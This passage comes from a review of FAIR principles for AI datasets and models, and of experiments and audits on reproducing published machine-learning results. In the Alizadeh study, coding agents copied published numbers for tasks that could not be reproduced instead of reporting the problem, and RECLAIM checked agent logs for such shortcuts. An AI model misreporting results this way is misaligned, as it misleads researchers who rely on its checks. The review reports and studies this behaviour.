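A working copy also let the team study how the model reaches its answers. They hid one input at a time and found that many made almost no difference. A smaller version with 2,842 parameters instead of 25,554 scored 98.62 per cent on the same measure of separation, compared with 99.02 per cent for the original. One input, a label for the quality of each particle track, seemed important when they hid it, but the model performed just as well when they retrained it without that label and other apparently redundant inputs. A user with only the finished weights would probably have wrongly concluded that the model needed the label, because retraining requires the training data and code.

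An inconsistency in the paper also shows why shared code is useful. The text describes up to 30 particle tracks with 60 features each, while the table of settings gives 60 tracks with 30 features. A reader who rebuilt the model from the text alone might get it wrong, but can check the published code to see which is correct.

### A FAIR score before and after

In *Making Machine Learning Datasets and Models FAIR for HPC* (high-performance computing, the use of supercomputers), Lin, Liao and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of FAIR work on a score. They worked with a dataset of 2,688 samples and a decision tree trained on it. The dataset came from XPlacer, a tool that uses machine learning to help programs manage memory on graphics processors.

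The team combined a questionnaire from the RDA with the metrics of F-UJI, an automated checker, to make a list of 47 indicators. The dataset earned a point for each indicator it met in full. Its score rose from 9 points (19.1 per cent) to 39 (83.0 per cent).

Much of the improvement took little effort. The team uploaded the data to Zenodo, which supplied a DOI, and satisfied eleven more metrics by filling in the upload form. They also chose a standard licence. Describing individual values took more work. They extended a vocabulary for supercomputing, then used software to convert each row of the spreadsheet into linked data. For example, a transfer of 7,872 kilobytes became a record that separately gives the quantity, its unit and a link to the definition of each. The biologist would have to do the same with the "temp" column in the pond file.

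Two points in the final score depended on the team's own judgement. F-UJI gave the dataset only partial credit for its technical description and its provenance, but Lin and colleagues attributed this to limitations in Zenodo and F-UJI and counted both as passes. Without those two points, the score would have been about 79 per cent. The team's explanation is reasonable, but it was assessing its own work, and automated scoring tools also give different results from one another.

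Lin and colleagues chose XPlacer because its makers had documented it unusually well, explaining every column and how they produced the data. A careful person could probably have used it from the start, yet it first scored 19.1 per cent because it lacked an identifier, a licence and metadata that software could read. The rise to 83.0 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how much easier the data became for people to use. The team didn't measure whether anybody found the dataset sooner, made fewer mistakes with it or trained a better model.

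### The missing comparison

These three projects are good evidence that researchers can make a model FAIR, at least with help from a national laboratory. The X-ray and particle-physics teams also showed that other people or other machines could get matching results, which supports the modest claim that good records make responsible use easier.

Duarte and colleagues can't show how much of the success came from FAIR. The particle-physics data were already public and an earlier paper had described the model, so a competent physicist with an ordinary folder of code might have retrained it just as successfully. The team says its principles simplified the move between machines, but it didn't time the same move without the template.

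The project teams also had reasons to want their projects to work. Each was testing its own definition, template or scoring method, and the US Department of Energy funded all three. The leader of the X-ray project co-wrote the particle-physics paper, and members of all three teams co-wrote the 2023 paper by Huerta and colleagues. This is normal at the start of a field, when few others would do the work, but it makes the three successes less independent than they look. Other teams may also have tried and failed without publishing their attempts.

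A stronger test would take, say, forty published models of similar quality, add identifiers, full metadata and containers to twenty chosen at random, and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers with no connection to the project would then try to run all forty and look for planted errors in the data. The difference in results between the two groups would estimate the effect of the FAIR work.

Even this experiment could hardly support Huerta and colleagues' suggestion that, where reproducibility cannot be guaranteed, FAIR data and processes can help to establish "at a minimum scientific correctness". The leaky frog model is a counterexample, because its 94 per cent result was reproducible but misleading.

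### Formats for datasets, models and runs

A team that wants to publish a FAIR model today doesn't have to invent its own records. Farrell, Adamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Open and Sustainable AI*, map their recommendations for the life sciences to more than 300 standards, tools and registries. Three of the standards divide the work between them:

- **Croissant**, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset for machine learning. An extension called Croissant RAI (for "responsible AI") adds information such as known biases.
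- **FAIR4ML**, from an RDA interest group, is a schema for describing a trained model.
- **RO-Crate** packages files together with a machine-readable description of them and of how they relate. A version called Workflow Run RO-Crate does this for one execution of a workflow.

For the frog model, the Croissant record would describe the 900 rows and the FAIR4ML record would describe the model. The RO-Crate would record the training run that connects the rows to the model.

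Although the formats exist, Farrell and colleagues say that reusable models are "still not yet prevalent". They blame rapid adoption of AI, weak requirements from journals and funders, and a confusing choice of repositories. Even AlphaFold 2, the celebrated model that predicts the shapes of proteins, was released without some of the information others needed to build on it, so another group had to reimplement it as OpenFold, with all the relevant code and data.

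Full records of a run can also be too long and technical for most people to read. *Workflow Cards* (2026) proposes a short summary that software can generate from the full record. Unlike a model card, which describes a model in general, a workflow card describes one run and never changes afterwards. The table below shows the main fields of a published workflow card for a climate model forecast.

| Field | Entry | What it tells a reader |
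|---|---|---|
| Description | A week's forecast in 28 steps of six hours | What the run was for |
| Start and end | 25 May 2026, 12:33:50 to 12:33:52 | The run took under two seconds |
| Status | Completed | The software reported no failure |
| Code repository and version | Private | An outsider can't see which code ran |
| Operating system | Darwin 25.3.0 | It ran on an Apple computer |
| Runtime environment | ~ | Nobody captured this |
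| Main software | Python 3.13.11 | Part of what is needed to repeat the run |
| Model file | dlesym_finetuned.pt, 1,965 bytes | Which model it used |
| Starting conditions | input_tensor_0.pt, 8,390,234 bytes | Which data it used |
| Output | output.nc, 1,500 bytes | Where the forecast is |

The mark for a missing value is a good idea, because a blank could mean either that a field didn't apply or that somebody forgot to fill it in. Judging by the file sizes, the run was probably a small trial. At four bytes each, 1,965 bytes would hold fewer than 500 numbers, which is tiny for a climate model. The output file has room for about 13 numbers per step, although the card describes it as a full seven-day forecast. The status field and the description don't indicate that the run was small, but a reader can work it out from the sizes.

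The card also falls short of FAIR in two ways. It gives file names instead of the persistent identifiers that F1 calls for, and the template allows this because it accepts a path as a reference. The required repository field contains only the word "private", which is of no use to outsiders.

In one of two tests of the cards, the team took five sets of real model and dataset documentation from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and had an AI model invent matching workflow cards. Another AI model then answered 33 questions from the documents, and two more scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.611 with all the cards and 0.265 without the workflow card. Because the workflow cards described invented runs, this shows only that the template can hold information that other cards leave out.

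The other test used real records from a climate workflow. AI models answered 17 questions either from a workflow card or by querying the database of full records, and their average mark was about 0.87 with the card and 0.45 with the database. A human expert also marked the answers and preferred those based on the cards. Unlike the three demonstrations, this test has a proper comparison, but it only compares two ways of presenting the same records. It is useful evidence that a good summary helps, but it does not show whether the readers of a card would catch a mistake in the science.

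### How 67 experts chose ten practices

Osmenaj, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of these records researchers with limited time should create first. *FAIR Principles Implementation in ML/AI* describes their Delphi study, a series of surveys in which people vote, receive feedback and vote again. The study was part of Skills4EOSC, a European training project.

The organisers drew 26 possible practices from the literature and cut them to 20 with advice from the RDA group behind FAIR4ML. They sent 183 personal invitations and contacted 43 AI networks. In the summer of 2024, 67 people from 15 countries, mostly in Europe, rated each practice from 1 (not recommended) to 5 (strongly recommended). A practice made the list if at least 60 per cent of them gave it a 5. Six did so at once, eight dropped out, and six were borderline. In the next round, 54 of the experts voted on the borderline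 practices and on six new ones that participants had suggested. Four more reached the threshold, making ten:

1. Give the model a globally unique persistent identifier.
2. Describe it with rich metadata.
3. Let people and software retrieve it through its identifier by an open, standard protocol.
4. Report its evaluation results in the metadata.
5. Document the input and output formats and any preprocessing.
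6. Write the metadata in a documented and accessible format.
7. Link to related objects, such as code libraries and software environments.
8. Attach a clear licence.
9. Report any ethical considerations from the model's development.
10. Explain how to deploy it.

The experts did not agree on persistent identifiers, the first FAIR requirement, until the second round, when they also agreed on the practices for retrieval, links and ethics. They agreed sooner on practices that help people run a model, such as instructions and input formats.

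The ten practices don't explicitly include identifying a model's training data in its record. Practice 7 could cover the training set as a "related" object, but its examples are all software. A team could therefore follow all ten practices and still leave out the link that the search for withdrawn pond data depended on. Duarte and colleagues explicitly include that link.

The vote is a reasonable guide to what practitioners consider important. It can't show that the practices work, because the experts gave opinions and didn't test any models. People who answer a long survey about FAIR are also likely to favour it already. The organisers invited all 67 experts to discuss the results at a final online meeting in January 2025, and five attended.

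### Proposals that go beyond FAIR

Many of the same communities now accept that FAIR data can be unfit for AI, but they haven't agreed on what else the data need. EOSC's *FAIR Data and AI TF Charter* (2026), which sets out the work of a European task force, reports that identifiers and licences for datasets are widely in place but reusability lags. It suggests that members write a paper on the documentation, provenance and signs of quality that make data ready for AI.

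FAIR-R, where the extra letter stands for readiness, is one of the simpler proposals. As the UC3M Open Science Lab in Spain describes it, data should have suitable labels if a model will learn from labelled examples, and should otherwise give comprehensive and representative coverage. This addresses a real weakness, because the photographs of mostly pale skin would fail on coverage for a model meant for everybody. But coverage depends on the use. The twelve ponds may represent one valley well and the rest of the country badly, so nobody can certify them as representative for every use. FAIR-R is a conceptual framework, and the lab offers no test of it.

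FAIR² is a more detailed specification. *From FAIR to FAIR²*, a poster by Gonzalez and Hill, two of the specification's developers, assigns existing standards to each FAIR letter and adds Croissant and Croissant RAI to make data AI-ready and to disclose bias. Software can check whether a record has the required structure. Each dataset also gets a certificate, an article and an interactive website with an AI assistant. The poster gives no results from users or models, so FAIR² is best seen as a product built on sensibly chosen standards.

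The AI-FAIR criteria, which Campolongo and colleagues published in November 2026, ask for four types of metadata:

- **Structural metadata** describe formats, variables and how files relate, so that software can load the data.
- **Scientific metadata** explain how people made the observations and what they mean.
- **Provenance metadata** record sources, processing and credit.
- **Governance metadata** state permissions, restrictions and duties, including those under the CARE principles.

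In the pond file, a zero might mean that the biologist looked and found no frogs, or that a storm prevented the visit. A model that treats both as "no frogs" will learn a false association between storms and the absence of frogs. The scientific metadata would separate the two cases, and Campolongo and colleagues ask data providers to distinguish true absences from missing data. They also want corrections to be added to the original dataset. If a modeller notices the copied readings from pond 7, the biologist should be able to add the correction there and credit the modeller.

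Their scoring method divides the work between an AI agent and a simple script. The agent collects the metadata, rates each item on a checklist as "meets", "partial", "does not meet" or "not applicable", and keeps the evidence for each rating. The script converts the ratings to fixed numbers, leaving out the "not applicable" ones, and averages the rest. It reports an overall score and separate scores for readiness for machine learning, readiness for a particular task, traceability and ethical stewardship.

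This makes the arithmetic repeatable, but the agent's ratings still need checking. The individual ratings are more useful than the average, which can hide a serious gap. A dataset that met nine of ten equally weighted provenance items and lacked only its version number would score 90 per cent, but the pond survey's curators still couldn't trace the Fahrenheit error. The National Ecological Observatory Network and NatureServe, two American providers of biodiversity data, have begun trying the tool on their own datasets. Campolongo and colleagues report no scores yet, and biologists are still reviewing the checklist.

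Biomedical researchers have gone furthest in applying their own proposal. *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data* (Clark, Caufield and colleagues, 2026) sets out 28 criteria for Bridge2AI, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health. The first four, called "Level 0", come from FAIR. The others cover provenance, characterisation of the data, explainability before modelling, ethics, sustainability and computability.

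Several of these criteria cover things that FAIR does not. Data providers must describe known biases, explain why values are missing, and list both appropriate and inappropriate uses. They must also supply a way to verify that files are unchanged, such as a checksum, note any considerations for splitting the data, and identify the people responsible. Each project has a governance chair who certifies every release and answers questions about it, so an editor or a patient group can hold someone accountable. The programme has software that produces much of the documentation, and *FAIRSCAPE* describes how the software records provenance and the structure of datasets.

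Clark and colleagues link the more than 10,000 retractions of scientific papers in 2023 to failures of data integrity and provenance, and call end-to-end traceability "the specific remedy". Traceability would make some kinds of fraud harder, particularly if it led back to raw files from an instrument or a hospital. But a checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed it, so invented measurements can still have a valid checksum and an orderly provenance record.

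The programme has applied the criteria to its four main datasets, which cover cell maps, hospital records, voice recordings and type 2 diabetes. A dataset passes or fails each criterion, and its score in each of the seven areas is the percentage of criteria it passes. The criteria can therefore be used on large and very different datasets, though the people who wrote them also built and scored these datasets. A pass often means that a description exists, so a severely biased dataset can pass the criterion on bias if its documentation discloses the bias. This helps careful modellers but doesn't prevent others from ignoring the problem. To learn whether high scores lead to better models, researchers would have to train models on high-scoring and low-scoring datasets and compare their predictions for new patients.

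## Experiments that try to reproduce published AI results

Several research groups have tried to reproduce published AI results from the materials the original researchers released. Unlike the teams behind the FAIR demonstrations, they work on other people's papers and report how often they fail. Their experiments can therefore test the claim that good records measurably improve outcomes. However, only two of the experiments compare papers that have code with papers that don't, and few examine how well the data were described.

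### Thirty highly cited studies

Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, selected the ten most-cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016 to reproduce. They did not attempt eight of the 30 because these needed data or hardware they couldn't realistically obtain. Of the other 22, seven had both code and data, and 15 had only data, so the team wrote the code for those from the description in the paper. They allowed 40 hours of focused work per paper and did not contact the original researchers, because they thought the documentation should contain everything needed to reproduce the results.

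The researchers looked for a link to the code in the paper, then searched Google and the main authors' web pages. If they found no code, they treated the paper as having none. A persistent identifier for the code would have made this search unnecessary.

The team defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset, so a paper could contain dozens. A rerun matched the original if it gave identical output, or different output that led to the same conclusion. A paper counted as a success if all the reruns the team completed matched the originals, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did.

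| Materials | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result | Reproduced at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The abstract gives the same percentages, but one label in the paper's longer results table contradicts them. The table marks a 2014 paper on classifying hyperspectral images as a failure, although the same row shows that the team completed six of the 16 experiments and all six agreed with the original. If that label were right, the count for code and data would fall to five of seven. But the row's figures meet the team's own definition of success, so the label is almost certainly a mistake and six of seven is correct. The table also marks four other papers as partial successes when they meet the definition of full success, but this doesn't affect the last column.

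The definitions of full and partial success are generous. The team finished every experiment in only three of the 22 papers, and none of those three came with code. One paper counts as a full success because the team completed one of its ten experiments and that result agreed with the published one. Another counts as a partial success, although only one result agreed, seven disagreed, and the team never completed the other 60 experiments.

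The time limit also favoured papers with code, because writing code from a description takes time. All five papers with no result lacked code. The team recorded lack of time as the reason for three of them, and the descriptions in the other two were too unclear to follow. Without these five papers, the rate for papers with only data would be five of ten.

Counting experiments instead of papers removes the advantage of code. Based on counts calculated from the table's percentages, about 20 of 45 completed experiments with code agreed with the original results (44 per cent), compared with about 41 of 74 without code (55 per cent). Two papers cause this reversal. One had code, and all 24 of its completed experiments disagreed with the original. The other had no code, and 34 of its 46 completed experiments agreed. Without these two papers, the counts are 20 of 21 with code and 7 of 28 without.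 Counting by paper is still better because experiments from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, but it leaves only 22 cases, so one unusual paper can noticeably change the result.

### How certain the difference is

One more failure among the seven papers with code would have lowered their rate by 14 percentage points. A Wilson interval shows which underlying rates are reasonably compatible with such a small sample. For a proportion p of n papers, the ends of the interval are:

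(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of results reproduced is about 49 to 97 per cent with code (six of seven) and about 15 to 58 per cent without it (five of 15). These intervals are wide and overlap, so code might make a very large difference or hardly any.

The intervals overlap slightly, so they don't show whether the two rates differ. Fisher's exact test compares the rates directly by calculating how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. The team reproduced 11 of the 22 papers at least in part. If code made no difference, every set of 11 papers would be equally likely, and there are 705,432 such sets. Of these, 22,386 include six or all seven of the papers with code, and another 22,386 include one or none. Together these make up 6.3 per cent of the total, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.06, just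 above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the team had reproduced five of the seven papers with code instead of six, the p-value would be about 0.17.

The most likely explanation is still that sharing code makes results easier to reproduce, because rebuilding a program from a few pages of prose is hard. The exact rates are less reliable. Gundersen and colleagues call their estimates highly uncertain, and they cite three earlier projects that ran shared code and data and could repeat only 25, 26 and 32 per cent of the studies. Highly cited papers may also be easier to reproduce than most because many people have already used their methods. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The embrace of open science*, nevertheless reuse the rates from these 22 papers in a study of 56,800 papers.

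### Wrong dataset versions and undescribed splits

The team listed 20 kinds of problem and recorded how many papers had each. The problems most relevant to FAIR were in data documentation. In five papers, the specified dataset did not match the version online. Four papers did not explain how the researchers divided the data into training, validation and test sets. The team failed to reproduce any paper with either problem.

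Model B in the pond example had the same fault, because its record identified the survey but not its version. An identifier for each version would have prevented this kind of mismatch, and a detailed provenance record would have described the split. The team often had to guess which dataset was the right one. They assumed that an online dataset matched the one in the paper if it had the same name or if its download page cited the same article.

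This pattern could still be partly due to chance. If the five papers with mismatched datasets had been picked at random from the 22, the chance of all five being among the 11 unreproduced papers would be about 1 in 57. That is fairly unlikely for a single problem, but the team looked at 20 problems, so a few were bound to coincide with failed reproductions by chance.

Gundersen and colleagues also conclude that the quality of code documentation hardly matters as long as researchers share the code. The evidence for this is much weaker, since they recorded poor code documentation in only one paper. They could detect most code problems only in papers that shared code, and they reproduced nearly all of those papers. For example, four papers did not specify their random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and the team reproduced all four. As a result, missing seeds were the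 strongest sign of success in their statistical model. The model had 20 inputs but was fitted to only 22 papers, and the team measured its 91 per cent accuracy on those same papers, so its weights for each problem are unreliable.

Missing code may also explain why the data problems hindered reproduction so much. A script that loads the data usually shows which file the researchers used and how they split it, even if the paper doesn't. Good data documentation may therefore matter most when the code is unavailable.

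### Agents and 100 recent papers

AI agents can now do much of this work, which makes larger experiments practical. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. They sorted the papers into three groups by what each paper's researchers had released. The datasets were public in all three.

| Released by the researchers | Papers | What the agent had to do | Reproduced by the best agent |
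|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | Run the finished model | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | Train the model, then run it | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | Write the code from the paper | 5 (15%) |

For each paper, the team chose one number in advance from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim. For one paper, the number was an accuracy of 79.42 per cent on a set of satellite images. The agent had to run an experiment itself and get a result close enough to that number. An AI model then checked the logs for shortcuts, such as copying the number from the paper. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the AI model's scores and mostly agreed with them.

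DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best when it had code, and Muse Spark 1.2 did best without it. DeepSeek succeeded on 14 of 34 papers with everything released and 4 of 33 with data only, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. When only the weights were missing, it succeeded on 9 of 33, and that smaller drop could easily be chance. For the other three agents, having the weights changed the success rate by less than nine percentage points. The experiment therefore gives clearer support for releasing code than for releasing weights.

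Salunkhe and colleagues did not test the strongest agents available. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and they gave each agent only one attempt per paper. Failed attempts used an average of 29 per cent of their computing budget, so most of the agents gave up or submitted a wrong answer long before they ran out. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Better agents would probably raise all three rates, and might also narrow the difference between the rates because they would be better at writing the missing code.

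Some of the failures involved poor or conflicting records. In 38 runs, the agent measured the wrong released file or model. For seven papers, a setting in the model card or configuration file differed from the one in the paper. An identifier would not have helped with these conflicts, because the agent had already found both documents and needed to know which was correct.

### The ICML 2026 papers

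In the largest and least controlled experiment, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to choose a paper from ICML, another major machine-learning conference, use a coding agent to try to reproduce it, and publish a log of the attempt. The event ran for 19 days in July and August 2026. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 separate claims.

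An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51 per cent of the papers and counted 266 papers, or 12 per cent, as fully reproduced. It found that attempts had contradicted or disputed at least one claim in 23 per cent. Many of the remaining attempts were inconclusive because materials were missing or participants had run only a small version of the experiment. Participants chose their own papers, so these percentages apply to the papers they attempted, not to ICML papers in general.

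Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which suggests that the outcome often depends on who does the reproducing. The event uncovered real errors, including a flawed theorem and a case where the code trained the model towards a different goal from the one in the paper. But some of the supposed errors were mistakes by the people checking.

SAI, a project with a co-founder at the University of Chicago, applied a stricter measure to the 168 ICML papers selected for oral presentation, about 0.7 per cent of submissions. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that SAI completed its tests on 105 of them. It reproduced more than 40 per cent of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80 per cent in only eight. The article puts the median cost of fully reproducing a paper at about 8,900 dollars, with 17 papers costing over 100,000 dollars each, so few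 people will rerun even a perfectly documented model.

### Asking the authors first

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one of the mistaken accusations from the ICML event, in which the checkers had compared running times in different units. Dong, Zhang and Zheng tried to prevent such misunderstandings by involving the papers' authors. Before publication, they checked all 36 papers accepted by the STAI-X conference. For each of 133 figures and tables, the papers' authors filled in a checklist that named the script to run, the expected output and running time, and how much of the result outsiders could reproduce. Each checklist is a small metadata record for an individual result, which is more detail than FAIR specifically requires.

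An AI agent had 30 minutes to check each figure or table. It produced output for 48 and failed for 85. It judged that 68 of the 85 failures required nothing from the authors, for instance because they had already explained that privacy rules prevented them from sharing the full data. Three of the 48 that ran still needed a correction or explanation. After human review, the organisers sent authors 20 requests about ten papers.

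All 20 requests were resolved, although in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result. The authors had a strong reason to reply, because the conference would not publish a paper with an open request. In Bovens's terms, the conference was a forum that could ask questions and impose consequences, and the checklist gave it specific things to ask about.

Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of the checklists by repeating the audit of the ten papers that had received requests, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. With the completed checklists, 68 of 117 assessments resulted in requests for action, compared with 84 of 117 with the blank ones. This comparison changes the documentation while keeping the papers the same, which is rare in this field. But it measures the number of requests, and fewer requests are an improvement only if the missing ones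 were unjustified. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier test of a different checking tool, in which unchanged manuscripts received more favourable assessments when the authors' answers were rewritten to sound better.

### Social-science results that people had already checked

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) report much higher reproduction rates than the machine-learning experiments. They gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, and selected 221 results for them to reproduce. Claude Code correctly reproduced 93.4 per cent of the results, including every selected result in 78.0 per cent of the papers. The corresponding figures for Codex were 62.1 and 35.8 per cent.

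The rates are high partly because Alizadeh and colleagues had already run the code three times by hand and kept only results that came out the same each time, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. The experiment therefore measures how well agents can use working materials, not how much social science is reproducible. Some software was still missing, and some file paths worked only on the original researcher's computer. Claude Code fixed all of these problems without help, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8 per cent of the tasks.

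Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the original papers included. This extra documentation helped the agents run the code, and both improved slightly overall, but it made them less reliable as independent checkers. Without the papers, both had correctly reported every time that the results of the ten impossible tasks could not be reproduced. With the papers, Claude Code was right about these tasks only 63.3 per cent of the time and Codex 90.0 per cent, because they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting the problem.

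The rates in these experiments range from 8 to 86 per cent, largely because the teams measured different things.

| Experiment | Papers | What counts as reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and colleagues, code and data | 7 | At least one completed experiment agrees | 86% |
| Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code | 54 | Every selected result is right, after people had checked the materials | 78% |
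| Salunkhe and colleagues, everything released | 34 | One chosen number is close enough | 41% |
| ICML event, in Abid's account | 2,226 | The automated judge counts the whole paper as reproduced | 12% |
| SAI, as Huxiu reports it | 105 | More than 80 per cent of the claims hold | 8% |

### What the comparisons leave out

Gundersen and colleagues and Salunkhe and colleagues ran the two experiments that sort papers by their materials. Both included only papers with usable data, so their comparisons show what happens when researchers release code or weights. Neither team scored how FAIR the data were. Salunkhe and colleagues counted data as unavailable if people had to request permission to use them, and Gundersen and colleagues did not attempt papers that relied on closed data. Restricted hospital records would therefore not have qualified for either experiment, however FAIR they were.

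Nobody assigned papers to these groups at random, either. Researchers who release their code may be more careful, or their methods may be simpler and easier to share. One of the seven papers with code in Gundersen and colleagues' sample introduced XGBoost, a popular program for making predictions from tables of data. Its makers wanted other people to use it, so they had good reason to publish the code and make sure it worked. Requiring a careless team to release its code would not necessarily make its results as easy to reproduce.

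Released code also varies widely in how complete it is. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 papers and retrieved code for 87. There were only eight papers for which their AI system found the code behind every result it traced.

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 36 ICML papers in two conditions, which avoided the problem of comparing different papers. Agents received either the code as the researchers had released it or a package with repaired code, installation instructions, a script for each experiment and a guide explaining the choices behind it. An AI model had prepared each package by first working through the experiments. Four agents tried to reproduce 1,029 results three times in each condition.

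The packages raised the average success rate from 76.4 to 92.6 per cent. The weakest agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gained the most, rising from 67.6 to 90.8 per cent. The strongest, Opus 5, gained less, rising from 89.2 to 94.7 per cent, because it could already solve many of the problems without the packages. The rates are all high because Wang and colleagues used only results that people had already reproduced from the original code, excluding 434 of the 1,463 they started with.

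Good data records alone do not guarantee that a published result can be reproduced. When the code for one paper loaded the 10,000 validation images, it silently gave them all the same label. An agent that used this code got a loss (a measure of error) of 8.898, while the paper reported 2.303. With the repaired package, the loss was 2.288. The dataset's own labels were correct, so even a perfect description of it would not have prevented the error.

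In a smaller test with one agent and 12 papers, Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the package one at a time. Success fell from 93.0 to 87.8 per cent without the repaired code and to 89.2 per cent without the guide. The second drop is the best evidence here that written explanation helps even when the code works. But the team was testing its own method, and both conditions used the same data, so the experiment can't show whether FAIR data would make a difference. Successful reproduction also can't rule out data leakage.

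### The missing trial of FAIR itself

Evidence on open science more generally has similar gaps. A scoping review by Dudda and colleagues (2025) found 105 studies of efforts to improve reproducibility, but only 15 measured reproducibility directly. Most of the others measured something that might lead to it, such as whether researchers shared their data. *The academic impact of Open Science*, another scoping review from 2025, covers hundreds of studies and finds mostly positive or mixed effects, but it treats open data and FAIR data as a single category, so it can't separate the benefits of good metadata from those of free access.

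A brief search of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no trial that varied only how closely models or datasets follow the FAIR principles, but one may exist elsewhere.

The closest comparison is about finding data rather than reproducing results. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (Chen, Alrashed and colleagues, 2026) compares two similar AI agents on 58 short requests for data, such as "air quality baltimore". One agent used ordinary Google Search, which covers billions of web pages. The other used Google Dataset Search, which covers about 90 million datasets whose web pages describe them with schema.org, a standard set of labels that software can read.

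The agent that used schema.org records had 65.7 per cent higher precision in finding FAIR datasets than the agent that used ordinary search. The ordinary search agent found something for 40 per cent more of the requests, but 20.1 per cent of its results were pages of prose, such as articles and reports, and another 8.5 per cent were portals where the user would have to search again. Structured metadata is therefore an advantage for a researcher who wants a file to download, but searches that rely on it miss data that nobody has labelled.

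The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the agents used different search engines on different collections, so the more precise agent may have benefited from its search engine or its smaller, filtered collection as well as from metadata. Google, where Chen and colleagues work, runs both search engines. Second, the scoring favoured pages with identifiers, provenance and data dictionaries, which the agent that searched only labelled datasets was more likely to find. Its higher score therefore partly reflects how Chen and colleagues defined a good result. They also did not test whether anyone could use the data the agents found to train a model or check a published result.

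## Audits of papers, model documentation and FAIR scores

Rerunning a published AI study can cost thousands of dollars, so researchers who want to survey a whole field usually audit its documentation instead. People or software check papers, model cards or web pages for each expected item. An audit can cover tens of thousands of papers and show how documentation habits change over a decade, but it doesn't establish whether the documentation is accurate or did any good.

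### Code and data in 56,800 AI papers

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), the study of 56,800 papers that reuses Gundersen and colleagues' reproduction rates, is mainly an audit. It covers the main papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Coakley and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer seven yes-or-no questions about each paper from its text, with a quotation to support each answer. The questions were whether the paper provided its code, used an open dataset, explained how it split the data, outlined the algorithm in pseudocode, named the hardware, listed the software with version numbers, and described the settings of the experiment.

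The percentages below cover the 92 per cent of papers that reported experiments.

| What the paper provides | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open data | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| All seven | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The language model's answers seem accurate enough for these trends to be real. Coakley and colleagues labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand and compared their labels with the model's answers. On a measure that counts both missed items and false finds, the model scored above 90 per cent for most questions. Its lowest score was about 80 per cent, for data splits.

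A "yes" doesn't mean much, though. For code, the paper only had to mention a link, and nobody tested whether the link worked. For data, naming a well-known public dataset was enough. The makers of model B would therefore have passed, even though they left out the version of the pond survey. The group with the leaky frog model would also have passed if their paper described the random split.

### How 22 replications became a trend

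Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28 to 64 per cent. They didn't rerun any of the papers. They took the two rates from Gundersen and colleagues' 22 replications, 86 per cent for papers with code and data and 33 per cent for papers with only data, and applied them to the proportions found in the audit. For 2024 the calculation is:

(0.64 × 86%) + (0.27 × 33%) = 64%

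For 2014 it is:

(0.11 × 86%) + (0.57 × 33%) = 28%

Coakley and colleagues describe the reproducibility of papers with closed data as unknown, but their calculation in effect treats all of these papers as irreproducible. Such papers made up 32 per cent in 2014 and 9 per cent in 2024. Leaving them out would change the estimates to about 42 and 70 per cent, a much smaller rise. Even if sharing code made no difference, the estimate would go up by a third because more papers now use open data.

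The two rates are also very uncertain. Using the low ends of both confidence intervals would put the 2024 estimate at about 35 per cent, and using the high ends would put it at about 78 per cent. The calculation also assumes that rates from highly cited papers from 2012 to 2016 apply to ordinary papers in 2024. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call the estimate highly uncertain. The rise in sharing from 11 to 64 per cent is much more certain than the rise in reproducibility because it is based on a count.

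### Did checklists help?

NeurIPS began asking researchers to fill in a reproducibility checklist in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR has invited an optional statement since 2022. Coakley and colleagues compared how quickly each of the seven items was becoming more common at each conference before and after the change. Documentation was already improving beforehand, and the pace increased afterwards in only 15 of the 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance (p = 0.84).

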